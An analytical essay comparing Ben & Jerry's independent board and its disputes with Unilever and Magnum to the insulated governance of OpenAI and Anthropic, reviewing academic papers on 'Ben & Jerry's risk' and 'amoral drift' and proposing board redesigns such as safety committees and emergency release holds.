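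Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, compare the two AI companies with Ben & Jerry's in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They know of no other company that has combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians of a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests.

### A board with power over the brand but not the business

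Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a board it could not control. Nine of the 11 seats were for independent directors, who elected their own successors and could lose their seats only if a majority of them requested it.

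Unilever appointed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, who ran the company's finances and operations and to whom all its employees ultimately reported. Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, and it decided how to divide the company's charitable giving.

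For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The dispute that became public concerned Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman licensed since the late 1980s to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. The company removed the territories from Zinger's licence that October, but he kept selling there. According to Fried and Reiter, he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse sales in one area while selling in another.

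On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement," which the independent directors had wanted left out. They did not control the company's website, so they sent their objection to NBC News.

Unilever suffered most of the backlash. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, Zinger sued, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott. Ben & Jerry's board had tried to end Zinger's licence, but in June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks.

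The board sued in July, arguing that the transfer broke the 2000 merger agreement, as Fortune (2022) reported. The parties settled that December, so no court finally decided whether Unilever had the right to overrule the board. Zinger kept his rights, and Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years buying Palestinian almonds or helping the farmers directly. The board sued again in November 2024, saying that Unilever had broken these promises and blocked Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza.

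| Decision | What the board could do | What the parent did |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a Vermont factory, 2008 | Object on social grounds | Kept it open, according to the board |
| Wording of the 2021 announcement | Propose a text | Published different wording |
| Zinger's licence | Block uses of the trademark that harmed the brand's integrity | Gave him the business permanently |
| Donations under the 2022 settlement | Its chair chose the recipients, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent | Refused the choices; an arbitrator upheld the first refusal |
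| About $5 million a year for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | Divide the company's giving | Stopped paying in 2025 after a dispute over an audit |
| Membership of the board | Independent directors elected their successors | Imposed term limits and reportedly blocked a new director |

The last of these steps came as Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that this left two directors, both linked to the parent. Magnum maintains that the directors had become "ineligible" and that its contracts allowed its actions, according to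 ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

On 21 August 2026, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) explains that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf. Disputes over payments and the board's governance could continue, with Magnum as the main defendant. Fortune (2026) reported that Cohen has been campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand.

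The ruling exposes a weakness in the 2000 agreements, because a board that cannot sue in its company's name may struggle to enforce its powers. OpenAI's nonprofit is better placed because it is a party to the contract that gives its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a right to approve the company's actions on safety.

### "Ben & Jerry's risk"

Fried and Reiter use this term for the risk that insulated directors will harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They argue that a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward directors for achieving it, as it can for profit, and that investors cannot dismiss the directors. They conclude that nothing stops the directors from doing too much. Most critics had worried that directors would do too little.

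The directors clearly harmed Ben & Jerry's mission, since they ended up entrenching the sales they opposed. The harm to investors is harder to measure. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, but they acknowledge that it published disappointing results at about the same time. The article they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund, whose sale they use as an example, held $111 million of Unilever's shares, or less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, and the paper relies heavily on Unilever's court filings.

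Their second example is OpenAI, where they argue that Altman's dismissal in 2023 nearly wiped out investors and left the company less safe, because he returned while researchers concerned with safety, including Murati and Sutskever, eventually left. The Superalignment team's later shortage of chips supports their argument. But Murati and Sutskever had both signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, so their departures are weak evidence that the failed dismissal drove out safety experts.

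Fried and Reiter also doubt that either crisis would have happened under "normal directors" answerable to people with money at stake. Yet Market Basket's board answered to ordinary stockholders in 2014, and it nearly bankrupted the company by firing a popular chief executive. Showing that insulation causes such crises would require comparing how often they occur under insulated and ordinary boards. Two failures among three companies are too few for that, particularly as Ben & Jerry's arrangement had worked tolerably for 20 years.

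They do not propose a redesign of OpenAI's board and say they do not know whether insulating it is good for society. In the short run, they expect its directors to avoid confrontation, because rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They think the danger will grow as new directors arrive and politics change, just as nobody in 2000 foresaw Ben & Jerry's fight over the West Bank.

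Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large majority of stockholders could abolish the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). They call this a "kill switch" and expect future companies to copy it, though they accept that it makes the trust less able to protect the public. They also found that, under the charter in force that spring, some board decisions might need the votes of either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by preferred stockholders, while the trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board.

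Anthropic's listing in November 2026 weakened their case for it, because the investors they wanted to protect can no longer use the kill switch without the founders.

### "Amoral drift"

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, makes nearly the opposite prediction. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had coined "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies gradually abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders $5 a share above the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting more. A holder of 100 shares gains $500 by accepting, and that one decision almost certainly won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so even people who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who fear such a bid increase pollution themselves before one arrives.

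The chapter adapts this theory to private AI companies, which have few dispersed shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their investors' power but gave valuable equity to employees and cloud suppliers. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as investors do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or compute. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Because that sale closed three months after the dismissal, it also counts against the claim that the dismissal ruined investors.

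For the theory to hold, equity must strongly influence what employees want, and the board must have no comparable means of resisting them. The chapter's explanation of motives in 2023 is, by its own account, speculative. More recent evidence is mixed. In 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies, many of whom presumably own equity, asked for help in slowing AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed some training. But these pauses lasted weeks, and the theory is about drift over years.

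The best evidence of drift at OpenAI involves ordinary investors. Its 2019 structure capped their returns at up to 100 times their investment and left any excess to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, apparently in part because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on the change, according to Fried and Reiter. The chapter may therefore have dismissed traditional investors too quickly. The attorneys general then stopped OpenAI from also ending the nonprofit's control, so drift is not inevitable where an outside authority can object.

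The two accounts disagree less about 2023 than they seem to. OpenAI's directors had enough legal power to start a crisis but too little support among employees and suppliers to prevail. An insulated board can overreach in a single decision and still do too little for the rest of the year.

### Fan and Nguyen's safety committee

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They concluded that unusual structures do not spare a company the ordinary problems of boards, such as conflicts of interest and high turnover. Musk was the only director on xAI's board.

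They predicted "shadow governance" at Anthropic. The trustees can replace directors but cannot overrule their decisions, so directors may try to guess what the trustees want and consult them informally. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell who had decided what. The trustees also serve one-year terms, so they may leave before they know the company well. These predictions are reasonable, but confirming them would require board records or testimony from directors, and neither is public.

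Fan and Nguyen want states to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, modelled on the audit committees of listed companies. Its three independent directors, all experts in the subject, would order regular audits and recommend safety rules to the full board. Because the law would apply to every AI start-up, a careful company would be less likely to lose business to a rival without such a committee. Fried and Reiter also raise this problem of competition.

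The proposal depends on independent experts noticing dangers that managers miss or ignore. OpenAI's SSC is a partial test of this, since it has independent members and can halt a release, which is a stronger power than recommending rules. It did not prevent the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that anyone told it about the early warnings, and directors' expertise is of little use without such information.

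The experts could also be hard to find. Fan and Nguyen worry about directors and trustees with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. The people they mention include Paul Christiano, who now sits on the SSC. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would disqualify many of the people who know most about AI safety.

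### How far the comparison holds

Ben & Jerry's gave about 530 days' notice that Zinger's licence would end, and Unilever reversed the decision after 11 months, before it took effect. A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights has no such period in which to reverse its decision. An unnecessary halt to a release usually costs some weeks of revenue, while a mistaken release may be permanent. This is a reason to give insulated directors the power to halt a model, even if they sometimes use it badly. It is not a reason to let them dismiss a chief executive in haste, since the staff may leave before the board can change its mind.

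Ben & Jerry's independent directors could not appoint the chief executive or direct the company's money, whereas insulated directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can do both if enough of them agree. They could therefore do much more damage than Ben & Jerry's directors did. They are also harder to bypass. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and could hand the Israeli business to someone else, but OpenAI's investors cannot lawfully release a model that its Safety and Security Committee has stopped.

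Evidence can settle more of a safety dispute than of a political one. Researchers can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but no test could show whether selling ice cream in the West Bank was consistent with Ben & Jerry's values. Even with test results, researchers may still disagree about how much risk to accept.

The comparison is most useful as a warning about vague mandates. Ben & Jerry's agreements let its social mission "evolve" as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history. The board thought this mission and its duty to protect the brand covered the West Bank. Fried and Reiter point out that the listed priorities concerned matters such as sustainability and hormones given to cows, and that the charter called the mission "nonpartisan". OpenAI's agreements also define "safety and security" issues broadly. The definition includes every decision SSC members make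 in that role, and almost any AI project raises some safety question. A future SSC could stretch the phrase to cover a political cause, or a timid one could read it so narrowly that executives could move chips away from safety research without asking the committee.

### Redesigning insulated boards

#### Independent staff

Every employee at Ben & Jerry's reported to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen, so the board had to send its statement to a broadcaster. A few staff who worked only for the board could have published it. At an AI company, the main risk is that such staff come to see their job as finding faults, so a committee might limit their terms or recruit some of them from the company's safety teams. They would do more to prevent drift than overreach, because they would help directors notice small decisions before they added up.

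#### Written emergency procedures

Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) concludes from Fried and Reiter's paper that companies should define who has authority and how disputes move up the hierarchy. For a model release, a rule could let the safety committee's chair impose a 72-hour hold as soon as a specified test fails. The release would stay blocked until the committee voted, and the committee would have to give its reasons in writing. A rule for dismissing a chief executive could require suspension and a chance to respond first, unless delay would be dangerous.

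Such rules make it harder for a board to act rashly or to do nothing out of timidity. They cannot cover every emergency, so the committee would still need a general power to act, which it could use on condition that the full board reviewed the decision within, say, two weeks.

#### Removal for cause

Unilever had no right to remove an independent director, even for misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported Mittal's allegation that Unilever threatened to accuse her publicly of financial misconduct unless she left the board. Magnum then removed Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, through a retroactive term limit, which did not require proof of misconduct. A fairer agreement would have let a court or arbitrator hear the accusation and remove her only if it was true.

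"Cause" would have to mean something like dishonesty, a serious conflict of interest or persistent neglect. If directors could be removed for good-faith decisions that lost investors money, they would no longer be insulated. This remedy would not have stopped the 2021 announcement, which was arguably a misreading of the board's powers rather than misconduct. Fixed terms agreed in advance would help more with that problem, because they bring in new directors without making anyone's seat depend on a single decision.

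A kill switch goes further, because it lets investors remove directors without cause. A company that has one could delay its effect for 90 days and keep existing safety orders in force until the new directors had reviewed the evidence. Investors could then remove directors they distrusted without using the switch to force through a particular release.

#### Outside review

In one of the few Ben & Jerry's disputes that was clearly resolved, an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably refused Mittal's choice of charities. The arbitration took months, which would be far too slow for a decision about a model release but acceptable for deciding whether a committee had exceeded its mandate. For urgent cases, a company could keep a small panel of technical experts on call and let either executives or directors ask it for an opinion within two days. The directors should make the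 final decision, because a panel paid by the company may want to be hired again.

#### Pay and debt tied to safety

The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests changing the incentives of employees and investors. A company could award staff more shares if it met safety targets and fewer if it had accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety honestly, and according to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's trust could do it. But these awards typically pay out after three years, and some harms may take longer to appear.

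The company could also sell low-interest debt that converts into shares if it abandons its mission, diluting other shareholders. According to the chapter, private start-ups probably could not find enough buyers who cared about the mission. Anthropic has more potential buyers because it can now sell securities to the public. The contract would still have to define abandonment precisely enough for a court to recognise it.
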